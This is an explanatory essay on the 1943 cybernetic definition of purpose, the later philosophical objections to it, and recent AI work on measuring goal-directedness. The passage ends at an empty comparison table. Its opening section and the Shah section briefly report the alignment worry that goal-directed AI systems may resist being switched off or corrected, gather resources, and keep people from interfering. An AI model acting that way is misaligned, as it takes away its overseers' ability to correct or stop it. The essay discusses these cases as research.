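# The 1943 cybernetic definition of purpose and the debate on goal-directed AI

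## What the 1943 paper says about purpose and feedback

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the objectives that people intend. That work depends partly on an older question about what it means for anything, living or built, to have a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed an answer that described animals and machines in the same terms. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist at Harvard Medical School, Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Julian Bigelow was an engineer. The seven-page paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

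The question has practical importance for alignment researchers because a capable system with the wrong goal could work against people, and do so competently. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system misaligned when it pursues unintended objectives. They also describe the standard worry that a strongly goal-directed agent, whatever its goal, will probably do better if it stays in operation, gathers resources and keeps people from interfering, and so has a reason to do all three. A system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. The evidence is still thin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction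 of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing a goal, but accounts differ on what that involves. A behavioural definition refers only to what a system does in response to its surroundings, not to its inner workings. In the AI literature, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action from what it observes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write it as the probability of each action in each state. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, count a policy as goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its actions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function. The 1943 paper uses neither term. It defines a goal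 as a single final condition and does not rank the outcomes that fall short of it.

### Wartime origins

The paper grew out of work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so gunners had to aim at where the plane would be, and from 1940 Wiener worked with Bigelow on a device to predict this from the plane's recent track. In his confidential final report, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942), Wiener described early trials in which a predictor tuned for straight flight overshot enormously whenever the plane changed course. He had to trade accuracy against stability. The finished method brought no practical gain over a simpler one that extended a straight line from an earlier point on the plane's track. With any burst within 40 yards counted as a hit, Wiener's method scored 43 hits to the simpler method's 41 on one test course, and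 48 to 53 on another.

The project's lasting result was a way of looking at people. Wiener had no access to the enemy pilot, so he treated pilot and plane together as a servomechanism, a machine that corrects itself by feedback. He then treated the gunner on his own side the same way, as the historian Peter Galison explains in an interview, Najafi and Galison (2003), *The Ontology of the Enemy*.

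In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalled how the study of feedback led to physiology. Someone who picks up a pencil does not decide which muscles to contract. At each stage, the movement reduces the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up, so the nervous system needs information about how much remains. Engineers knew that if the feedback in a ship's steering gear is too abrupt, the rudder overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, until the mechanism breaks down. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved like this. He immediately said that some did, and that their condition, called purpose tremor, was often associated with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

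Rosenblueth had spent more than a decade at Harvard working alongside Walter Cannon, the physiologist known for homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, doubts that the paper's idea of purpose came from Cannon, partly because homeostasis keeps an organism alive, while a torpedo's steering does not preserve the torpedo. Rosenblueth first presented the ideas he had developed with his coauthors in May 1942, at a small invited meeting on "Cerebral Inhibition". According to the American Society for Cybernetics, in *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, his talk overshadowed the planned topics of hypnotism and conditioned reflexes.

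### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with the behaviouristic method, which examines an object's output and how that output relates to its input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any external event that modifies the object. They contrast this method, which leaves out the object's structure, with "functional" analysis, which is chiefly about internal organisation. The behaviouristic method is attractive because it applies to both organisms and machines, which have inputs and outputs even though organisms are largely protein and machines largely metal. Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings that an observer could detect from outside. This definition covers nearly everything, so they narrow it by successive divisions.

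The first division is between active and passive behaviour, based on the source of the energy. Behaviour is active when the object supplies the output energy, even if it stored that energy from an earlier input. It is passive when the energy comes directly from the immediate input, as when someone throws an object, or stays outside the object throughout, as when a bird soars.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, or random, behaviour. Purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is the final condition that an object attains when it comes into a definite correlation, temporal or spatial, with something else, either an object or an event. A roulette wheel is not purposeful, since it was designed to be purposeless. A clock is a less obvious case. It was made for a purpose and runs in an orderly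 way, but it does not move toward any specific final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but attaining a goal is not intrinsic to its performance, because its user can also fire it at random. The paper classes a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as intrinsically purposeful. It relies heavily on the word "intrinsic" but never defines it.

Purposeful behaviour divides again according to whether it uses feedback. Engineers used that term broadly for any return of output energy as input. In an amplifier, the returned fraction has the same sign as the original signal and adds to it, so the feedback is positive. Rosenblueth and colleagues mean negative feedback, in which the object's distance from the goal controls its behaviour, and signals from the goal limit outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. They call purposeful behaviour that uses negative feedback teleological, borrowing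 the philosophers' word for explanation by ends.

Purposeful behavior is non-teleological when no feedback from the goal guides it while it is under way. When a snake strikes at a frog, no feedback from the frog guides the strike once it has started; nerve impulses would hardly have time to travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles. The same is true of a machine that cannot sense light but has been set to hit a luminous object.

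Finally, teleological behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba only follows the source to which it reacts. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because scent gives only spatial information and prediction also needs a time axis. A cat chasing a mouse does predict, because it runs toward where the mouse will be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat has only one path to foresee. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the path of the stone, and shooting with a sling or a bow is of higher order still. The authors suggest, without offering experimental support, that rats and dogs probably cannot manage the third or fourth order, and that this may be one of the differences between humans and other animals. They also concede that each division picks out one feature arbitrarily and that many other classifications would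 be possible.

Later writers tend to reduce the scheme to the idea that purpose is negative feedback. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes Wiener as coming to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback and of systems that minimise a gap. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits the 1943 paper with much the same account of goal-directedness. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) says Rosenblueth and Wiener defined goal-directedness as adaptive behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This summary fits only what the 1943 paper calls teleological behaviour. In that paper, "purposeful" means open to interpretation as directed to a goal, so the striking snake is purposeful even though there is no feedback during the strike.

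The thermostat is another later addition; the word does not occur in the 1943 paper. Nahas lists it beside the torpedo when summarising the classification, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use it in *Discovering Agents* as a borderline case in their own test for agents.

### Tensions in the text

The compressed version has some support in the original. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", arguing that some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. Yet almost immediately they describe a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas attributes this to an equivocation: a signal from the goal starts every purposeful act, but feedback continues to modulate the act only in teleological behaviour. This explanation fits the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but it fits poorly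 with the machine that cannot sense light, because the signal from the target reaches, at most, the person who aimed the machine. Even for the snake, a single glimpse before the strike is hardly control by the remaining error, which is how Rosenblueth and colleagues define feedback. The classification is more consistent if the sentence about "all" purposeful behaviour is a loose remark and not part of the definition.

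If purposeful behaviour is whatever an observer may interpret as directed to a goal, then purpose seems to depend on the observer. Yet "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also states that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". It argues that a person who lifts a glass of water selects a purpose, and the muscular sequence follows automatically. It adds that physiologists had failed to explain voluntary movement because stimulating the motor cortex with an electrode activates the outgoing pathways without setting off a purpose.

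This claim is about what happens inside an organism, which the paper's method excludes. The conflict is smaller if we treat the physiological fact as the source of the concept of purpose and the interpretive wording as the rule for applying it elsewhere. Even then, the experience of lifting a glass doesn't establish when an observer is justified in calling a torpedo purposeful.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call their broad definition of purpose "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keep the concept because they find it useful. They argue that the narrower term, "teleological", is more precise because they restrict it to reactions controlled by the error, the difference between the object's present state and the final state interpreted as the purpose. Even under this definition, someone still has to say which final state counts as the purpose. The broad definition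 was easy to criticize when the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in 1950.

### When feedback overshoots

A small calculation shows what control by error involves. It is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose a machine stands at some distance from its goal, and at each step it corrects a fixed fraction *k* of that error. Subtracting the correction from the error leaves

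next error = (1 − *k*) × present error.

If the initial error is 10 and *k* = 0.5, the next errors are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on toward zero. With *k* = 1.5, the machine overshoots the goal each time, giving errors of −5, 2.5 and −1.25, but it still settles. With *k* = 2.5, the errors are −15, 22.5 and −33.75, because each correction goes toward the goal but overshoots it by more than the previous error. The boundary between settling and diverging is *k* = 2, where the error alternates between −10 and 10 forever.

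Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the growing swings in words, using the example of a machine that steers toward a moving light. If it seriously overshoots when the light moves, it receives an even stronger stimulus to turn back, and if it overshoots again, the oscillations grow until it misses the goal altogether. Their explanation is subtler than a large *k*. Poorly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation, so the corrections enlarge the swing. They then compare the machine to a patient with cerebellar disease, who shows no obvious disturbance at rest. When the patient is asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. From this similarity they conjecture that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement. Wiener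 later described the paper as a statement of program for experimental work still to come.

Neither the machine nor the patient reaches the goal, but the paper still describes both as having a goal and a purpose, so its definition of purposeful behaviour cannot require success. The paper is less clear about whether such behaviour is still teleological. Read strictly, feedback that has turned positive no longer satisfies "controlled by negative feed-back", although the patient's oscillating hand is plainly still moving in relation to the mouth.

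### Purpose without a cause in the future

Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that teleology was discredited chiefly because people took it to imply a cause that comes later than its effect. If a torpedo turns because it is going to hit a ship, a future event explains a present one, which seems incompatible with a world in which earlier states determine later ones. They complain that when scientists rejected backward causes, they also gave up the study of purpose.

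Error control removes the need for a backward cause. The torpedo turns in response to signals that reach it now, and it may never hit the target. In the calculation above, the present error and *k* fully determine the next error, and the goal is only the zero point for measuring error. A system can therefore be both teleological and fully deterministic. Under the paper's restricted definition, the opposite of teleological behavior is non-teleological behavior, such as the snake's strike, and both are deterministic wherever determinism applies.

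They go further and declare purposefulness "quite independent of causality", which is harder to understand. Nahas considers three readings. The authors may have been contrasting circular causation, in which effects feed back on their causes, with ordinary linear causation. The American Society for Cybernetics reports Rosenblueth's 1942 talk this way, but the printed paper never mentions circular causation, and its claim covers all purposeful behaviour, including the kind without feedback. They may instead have meant that purpose describes behaviour without explaining it. Nahas prefers a third reading, in which the functional study of an object's internal workings deals with causes and the behaviouristic study of its interactions with its surroundings deals with purposes. The paper's closing sentence supports this, since it assigns causality to "functional" relationships and teleology to behaviour.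 On this reading, the torpedo's wiring causes its rudder to turn, and an observer who never opens the casing can still describe the torpedo as pursuing a ship.

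## Richard Taylor's objections and later accounts of goal-directedness

The 1943 paper gained importance after Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948, which led Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, to return to it. Taylor (1950) criticised its definitions one by one in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Rosenblueth and Wiener, writing without Bigelow, replied that he objected to almost everything in their paper. Taylor answered with a rejoinder, and *Philosophy of Science* published all three pieces in its October 1950 issue.

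The main disagreement was over whether an observer can identify a purpose just by looking at what a thing does. Rosenblueth and Wiener held that one recognises purpose from the nature of the act, not by studying or speculating about the structure of the thing that acts, according to Rózsahegyi's 1969 Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*.

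### Does the definition cover too much?

Taylor points out that a static object behaves whenever the things around it move, because the 1943 paper's definition of behaviour includes any change relative to the surroundings. This is true, but it is a weak objection to the paper's account of purpose, in which only active behaviour can be purposeful. A static rock is not active in the 1943 sense because it supplies no energy.

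The word "correlation" causes more trouble. Taylor notes that the 1943 paper uses it only once and never defines it, so he gives it its ordinary meaning, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. That reading supports an argument that the definition is too broad:

1. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation with another object or event.
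2. A correlation is any mutual relation.
3. Almost everything that acts ends up in some relation to something.
4. So almost all active behaviour has a goal.

A firework supplies its own energy, so its behaviour is active, and it ends as a burnt tube at a definite distance from a particular tree. Nobody thinks it was aiming for that spot. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" leaves it to the observer to interpret behaviour as purposeful or not, and gives no rule for rejecting an interpretation.

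In Rózsahegyi's reconstruction, Rosenblueth and Wiener answer that the final condition has to be part of how the object works. When a wall clock stops at eleven, its hands have reached a final position, but that position doesn't explain how the clock ran before it stopped. The presence of a target, however, changes how the whole mechanism of a target-seeking torpedo runs.

This excludes the firework, but it seems to depend on the object's inner organisation, which an observer of behaviour was not supposed to need to know. An experiment can largely resolve this conflict, because the torpedo turns when someone moves the ship, while the firework does not change course when someone moves the tree.

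### The car and the pedestrian

Rosenblueth and Wiener imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. The passage appears at the start of *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control.

Taylor turned the example against them in his rejoinder. The car gets closer to the man and may even hit him. Perhaps the driver wants to run him over, perhaps the driver only wants to frighten him, or perhaps the brakes have failed and the collision serves no purpose at all. His argument comes to this:

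1. The same behaviour can go with different purposes, or with none.
2. A purely behavioural definition must treat the same behaviour in the same way.
3. So a purely behavioural definition cannot capture purpose.

The exchange in the journal ended with the rejoinder. A defender of the 1943 definition could still reply that behaviour includes what the car would do in other circumstances. If the man jumps aside, a car with failed brakes goes straight on, while a murderous driver swerves after him. A driver who only wants to frighten him will brake at the end. Such tests distinguish many cases that look alike on a single occasion, but not all, since a driver who means to brake may misjudge the distance. Taylor's objection is very strong against a definition based on the path the car actually took, and weaker against one based on everything the car would do.

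Rosenblueth and Wiener had also complained that Taylor gave no account of purpose himself. He accepted the complaint and proposed that purposeful behaviour presupposes a desire and a belief about the future, both present before the behaviour begins. He used "belief" broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Rózsahegyi agrees with Taylor about conscious human action but thinks he dismissed the machine case without asking what limited sense "purpose" might have there. Taylor's broad use of "belief" also makes it harder to explain why a torpedo has no beliefs, since a belief in his sense doesn't require thought.

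### Goals that do not exist

The definition may also cover too little, because people look for things that do not exist:

1. In teleological behaviour, signals from the goal guide what the object does.
2. Something that does not exist sends no signals.
3. People sometimes pursue things that do not exist, and do so purposefully.
4. So the feedback definition leaves out some purposeful behaviour.

Rózsahegyi traces this problem to Taylor, who gave the example of someone who sets out to find the philosophers' stone, the substance that alchemists hoped would turn base metals into gold. Israel Scheffler, a philosopher of science and education, added the example of a person who aims to become humbler each day, which involves no object to look for. Taylor took such cases as a reason to doubt the value of the cybernetic approach. Scheffler thought the approach could explain much behaviour involving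 a target object, in both machines and living things, but failed where there was no such object.

The 1943 paper has a partial answer, because its broad class of purposeful behaviour includes acts without continuing feedback, such as a snake's strike. But it is implausible to put the alchemist in the same category. An alchemist tries a recipe, inspects the result and changes the recipe, which looks very much like correction by error.

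Scheffler also found a difficulty in cases where the target does exist. A final condition comes after the behaviour, so it cannot send signals during it. The signals come from the ship or the light, so Scheffler concluded that "goal" in this theory must mean the target object. Rózsahegyi disagrees, citing a remark in Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply that a light-sensitive machine may have the goal of seeking light or of avoiding it. The object is the same in both cases but the behaviour is opposite, so the goal has to be a relation to the light.

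Rózsahegyi's solution is to identify the machine's inner goal with its reference signal, the value that the machine compares with its actual state. In a ship's power steering, one voltage represents the rudder position that the helmsman has ordered and another represents the rudder's actual position. A unit subtracts one from the other, and the amplified difference drives a motor until the difference is zero. The voltage for the ordered position is the reference signal, and it represents the final condition before that condition exists.

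Domestic heating works in the same way. When someone sets the heating to 21 degrees in a cold house, the sensor measures the present temperature and the controller compares it with the setting. No signal comes from the goal, a room at 21 degrees, because it doesn't exist yet. Negative feedback therefore needs information about the present state and a standard to compare it with, rather than signals from the goal, and an alchemist has both. The phrase "signals from the goal" fits torpedoes and other target-seekers, and the missing-goal problem comes largely from treating them as the general case.

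This is a very simple version of the view that having a goal requires an inner representation of it. Taylor's version, which appeals to desires and beliefs, is much richer, and he could fairly object that a voltage is very different from an idea of the philosophers' stone. Either version weakens the behavioural definition, because a standard held inside a system is a fact about its inner workings.

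### The marble in the bowl

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, tried to define goal-directedness without referring to signals or representations. In his account, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour shows persistence and plasticity. Persistence means the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Plasticity means it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points.

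The firework fails this test because a gust of wind would carry it to another spot and nothing would bring it back. Nagel's own example, retold in Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, is the water content of mammalian blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

A marble in a bowl also passes this test. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. Yet hardly anyone would say that its goal is to be at the bottom. Nagel admitted that without a further condition the term would apply to "well nigh all processes".

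Bedau rejects the suggestion that the marble has a goal if somebody takes an interest in where it ends up, though this would suit the interpretive wording of the 1943 paper. He argues that undiscovered organisms surely exist, and that they have goals although no one takes an interest in them. Caring about a marble also does not give it a goal.

Under the 1943 division between active and passive behaviour, the marble's return counts as active. The energy came from the nudge, but the marble stored it while moving up the side, and stored energy counts as the object's own in that scheme.

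Nagel answered by requiring that the variables be independent. In a goal-directed system, the value of one variable at a given moment has to be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. The marble fails this condition because its position in the bowl determines how strongly gravity pulls it back. But the condition also excludes control systems, which Nagel wanted to count as goal-directed. When a control system works properly, its corrections match the disturbances, so they are not independent of them.

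After the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticized the condition, Nagel revised it in 1977. The variables now had to be independent except for any balance the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning weighted arms that swing outward as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the steam supply. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. No law of nature links the two in the disconnected machine, so their connection comes from how the parts fit together.

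Bedau replies that the marble passes this test too, because shattering the bowl removes the connection between the marble's displacement and the force that returns it. Lifting the marble out of the bowl has the same effect without breaking anything. This answers a possible objection in Nagel's defense, that shattering the bowl destroys a part, whereas disconnecting a governor leaves both parts in working order.

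Bedau also argues that making a pendulum more complex does not give it a goal. If it hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, a second independent variable affects its motion. If it has a steel bob and a magnet underneath, it has two independent restoring forces. His most elaborate version depends partly on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, but it still has no goal.

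Bedau proposes value as the missing condition. If an animal had a marble-and-bowl organ that gave it a sense of balance, the physics would be the same as for an ordinary marble in a bowl, but the marble's movements would benefit the animal, and the organ would be part of a goal-directed system. He treats value as necessary but not sufficient, and he allows that the condition may be met if a suitable person believed or intended that the behaviour would be valuable.

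The example leaves open whether value is what makes the animal goal-directed. The animal already had the goal of keeping its balance, and the organ serves that goal. One could equally conclude that the marble on its own is not goal-directed because it isn't connected to something with goals.

### Behaviour that occurs because of its results

In the 1970s, the American philosopher Larry Wright explained goal-directedness in terms of why a behaviour occurs. In his account, a system does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour both tends to bring the goal about and occurs because it has that tendency. The second condition does not require a cause in the future, since the behaviour already has the tendency when it occurs.

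On Wright's account, the marble's rolling is not goal-directed, because gravity and the slope of the bowl would make it roll downward whether or not rolling tended to leave it at rest. A woodpecker pecks at bark because pecking tends to produce grubs. It may have learned to do this, or inherited the behavior from ancestors that fed better because they pecked. The account also covers the snake, which strikes because striking tends to catch prey, whether or not it uses feedback during the strike.

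Goals that do not exist are harder to explain on Wright's account. If no procedure tends to produce the philosophers' stone, the alchemist's behavior does not meet Wright's first condition. We could say instead that the alchemist acts because he believes the procedure will work, but then we are explaining his behavior by desires and beliefs, as Taylor did.

The word "because" also needs to be restricted. A snowdrift slows the wind, which makes the wind drop more snow, and the larger drift keeps slowing the wind. In a sense, the drift slows the wind because doing so tends to make the drift grow, but growth is not its goal. The obvious remedy is to count only histories of selection, learning or design. A trained AI system could then qualify as goal-directed if training preserved a behaviour because of its results.

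Wright's approach went against much of the earlier work. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, observes that most philosophers who had written on the subject tried to show that words such as "goal" and "purpose" can be replaced with non-teleological terms. He names Nagel among them, and lists Wright and Charles Taylor (not Richard Taylor) as notable exceptions.

### Which systems contain feedback?

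Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, points out that both sides in the 1950 dispute accepted the concept of feedback on roughly intuitive grounds. He notes that Taylor and Scheffler mainly attacked the behaviouristic assumptions and the choice of the word "teleological".

The intuition is less secure than it seems. Suppose a cup of coffee stands at 80 degrees in a room at 20 degrees and loses half the remaining difference every 20 minutes, so that the difference falls from 60 degrees to 30, then 15, then 7.5. The same equation described a machine correcting half its error at each step. If feedback requires only that error shrink, the coffee is controlling its temperature, and the marble again counts as using feedback too.

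An engineer would probably answer that feedback requires a measurement that controls a separate source of energy. In a heating system, a weak signal from the sensor switches on a powerful boiler. If someone cuts the wire between them, the house gets cold even though the sensor and the boiler both still work. Coffee cools without such a wire because the temperature difference itself drives the heat out. This distinction is sensible and also excludes the marble, but it makes feedback depend on how someone built the system or how it grew. Bedau classes the 1943 definition among those that rely on internal causal structure, even though Rosenblueth and colleagues presented their method as behaviouristic.

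Defenders of the cybernetic account think the resistance to it comes from a mistaken picture of causation. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* blames the influence of physics and B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, which both treated living organisms as Newtonian clockwork. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin argues that the usual one-way account of behaviour, in which earlier events inside and outside the organism cause what it does, does not apply to any control system with negative feedback. Yin regards organisms as collections of such systems, which control their own perceptual input. For instance, a driver on a windy road moves the wheel differently in every gust to keep the view of the lane much the same. The view is a better guide to what the driver is trying to do than any particular movement of the wheel.

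Yin's proposal fits well with the idea of a reference signal, since someone can try to obtain a perception that corresponds to a nonexistent target. But it does not solve the coffee problem, because we can say that a system controls its input only if we can already tell control from mere settling.

### Assigned and intrinsic goals

Another criticism accepts that a machine may contain real feedback but denies that the goal belongs to the machine. A knife has a purpose because its maker or user gives it one, whereas an organism seems to act for its own growth and survival. Nahas traces this contrast through Aristotle and Kant, who described an organism as a thing whose parts are each both means and end for the others.

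In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas argued against cybernetics that a torpedo serves a purpose but does not have one. In his view, a machine exists whether it is running or switched off, while an organism must keep its metabolism going to exist, so it has a stake in what it does. Nahas similarly argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. On this view, the 1943 paper gets the order of explanation backwards, because we understand what artefacts are for only through the agents who make and use them.

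Recent theorists of biological organisation have tried to make the difference more exact. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. Because persistence is therefore too weak a test, they ask where the standard for success comes from. A user or designer sets the thermostat's standard, whereas a cell's component processes help maintain the organisation that allows them to continue.

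In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described an animal that must keep certain internal variables within limits. A cat with no experience of fire may walk right up to it. If an ember burns the cat, some of those variables go out of range, and the cat changes its behaviour until they return. The cat need not foresee anything. An engineer could build a machine with the same two loops, one for ordinary responses and another that changes them when they fail. Rózsahegyi comments that someone would still have to supply the machine's limits, whereas the cat's limits follow from what keeps a cat alive.

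Rosenblueth and Wiener considered the designer's purposes irrelevant, and they have a good case. Whether a system is pursuing a goal is a separate question from where the goal came from. If a torpedo locks on to a friendly ship, people aboard would do well to treat it as pursuing them, even though the crew that fired it assigned it a different target. Jonas could call the torpedo's behaviour a malfunction, but that would not help anyone predict where it will turn next. The distinction matters for AI alignment because, if a machine's only goals were the ones people assigned to it, no machine could pursue an unintended objective.

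Self-maintenance is also an uncertain guide to what organisms pursue. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. A biologist can say that the sting maintains the colony, but then the organisation being maintained is no longer the individual that acts. The goal of Scheffler's person who wants to become humbler is even less obviously connected to staying alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson claim less than Jonas. They treat the internal origin of purpose as one sign among several, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

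## How Rohin Shah and "Discovering Agents" test for a goal

The best reply to Richard Taylor's car-and-pedestrian example was to count what a thing would do in other circumstances as well as what it did. Alignment researchers have separately reached the same idea. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah examined the common argument that very intelligent AI systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals and will work against people if those goals are even slightly wrong. He thought it unclear which systems the argument applies to. His post does not cite the 1943 paper.

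### Two ways to play tic-tac-toe

Shah imagines two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the board and the rules and uses minimax, a procedure that works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move for each position in a table. The two play identically, so nobody could tell them apart by watching ordinary games. If the winning rule is reversed, so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table program makes its old moves and loses to almost anyone.

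Shah concludes that we ascribe a goal to a system to predict what it will do in new situations. People who worry that a robot will resist being switched off, because it could then no longer fetch the coffee, are making such a prediction. The test works only if some descriptions don't count as goals. If "follow this table" counted, the table would be pursuing that goal under both rules. Shah excludes such goals but admits to having no theory of which ones to exclude. Shah's separate argument that any behaviour fits some utility function makes this problem worse.

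The example also assumes that someone gives the searching program the new rule. Without it, the program would keep trying to get three in a row and would lose as badly as the table.

Shah questions whether saying that a system has a goal describes the system or only reflects our ignorance of it. Before people understood natural selection, they explained living things by a designer's intentions, and the theory then let them make much more detailed predictions. Similarly, "it is pursuing a goal" may be what we say about any capable system whose workings we don't yet understand. If so, it is a poor basis for predicting that a superintelligent system will gather power. But Shah's own example suggests that ignorance isn't the only reason to describe a system this way, because we know exactly how the searching program works, and "it is trying to win" still predicts its moves after the rule changes.

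Shah originally held that a system is not goal-directed if it only seems so because it takes its goals from another agent. A reader objected that doing what someone else likes is also a goal. Shah later broadly agreed, writing "I would no longer call it 'not goal-directed'", but still thought the distinction important. In a comment on a later post, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019), Shah placed systems that learn a utility function from humans somewhere between goal-directed and not goal-directed. The concession fits the 2018 test well, because "it does what its owner wants" correctly predicts that a household robot will bring tea if its owner starts wanting tea instead of coffee.

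Another reader pointed out that someone had made the lookup table with a goal in mind. Shah agreed and added that this goal need not be inside the AI system. The same idea is central to "Discovering Agents".

### Systems that would adapt

DeepMind (2022) announced "Discovering Agents" as the first formal causal definition of agents. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper connects to cybernetics by citing Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and Wiener's *Cybernetics*, though not the 1943 paper, for the view that an agent's behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as "an alternative to, or an elaboration of" that view and of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as an agent when it is useful to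 understand its behaviour as trying to achieve something.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, and with probability *p* = 0.75 it moves the way it chose. Otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability *q* = 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. A mouse that chooses right can succeed by moving right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

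0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds 30% of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1, the two success rates swap, and a mouse that knows about the move will go left. Making the ice so slippery that *p* = 0.25 also swaps them. A smaller change may not change the mouse's behavior. With *q* = 0.6, choosing right still succeeds 55% of the time, so even a perfectly informed mouse keeps going right. A system's failure to adapt is evidence that it lacks a goal only if the change made some other action better.

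The mouse also has to be able to find out about a change. Kenton and colleagues therefore rely on mechanism interventions, which change how one variable depends on others in a way that lets the system adapt its policy. For example, the trial might be repeated many times with a mouse that learns only from earlier trials. The mouse can't respond if the cheese is moved in a single trial, so the experimenter moves it in every trial and waits for the mouse's behavior to settle. Any change in the mouse's habits then shows what they depend on.

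Further interventions show which variables the mouse cares about for their own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, an ideal mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, and the method labels it a utility. The mouse's choice is a decision because the mouse adapts it for the sake of its effects. If the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, the mouse has no reason to adapt.

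A wooden door that swells in wet weather also responds to its surroundings, but it would swell even off its hinges, when it no longer kept anything out, so the method would not label the swelling a decision. This criterion is close to Wright's condition that the behaviour must occur because of what it tends to bring about, but Kenton and colleagues test the "because" with experiments.

The same reasoning distinguishes influence a system has from influence it aims at. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding a recommendation system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers commonly build such a model from data on how people reacted to past recommendations. If people became easier to sway, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude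 that such a system can still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system, along with their decisions and utilities, if five assumptions hold:

1. Each agent makes at least one decision that affects something it values, and separate agents do not share a utility.
2. Agents choose the best available policy after every intervention.
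3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch policy without a reason.
4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents can take account of the change.

Real animals and AI systems do not always choose the best policy, so the second assumption is at most an approximation. The fourth is a bigger problem for defining a goal, because it takes part of the answer for granted. The theorem guarantees that the procedure can separate ideal agents from everything else in a world where only agents adapt in this way. The proof cannot settle the philosophical question of whether a real system that adapts therefore has a goal.

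The first assumption excludes an important kind of AI assistant. In an assistance game, a robot and a human share a utility, but only the human knows what it is, and the robot has to learn it by observing the human's decisions. Kenton and colleagues' procedure wrongly merges the two into a single agent, and they hope to correct this in later work. Shah put this kind of assistant between goal-directed and not goal-directed.

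### Comparing the verdicts of 1943 and 2022

The two papers discuss few of the same examples, so about half of the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

| System | 1943 definition | 2022 definition |
|---|---|---|
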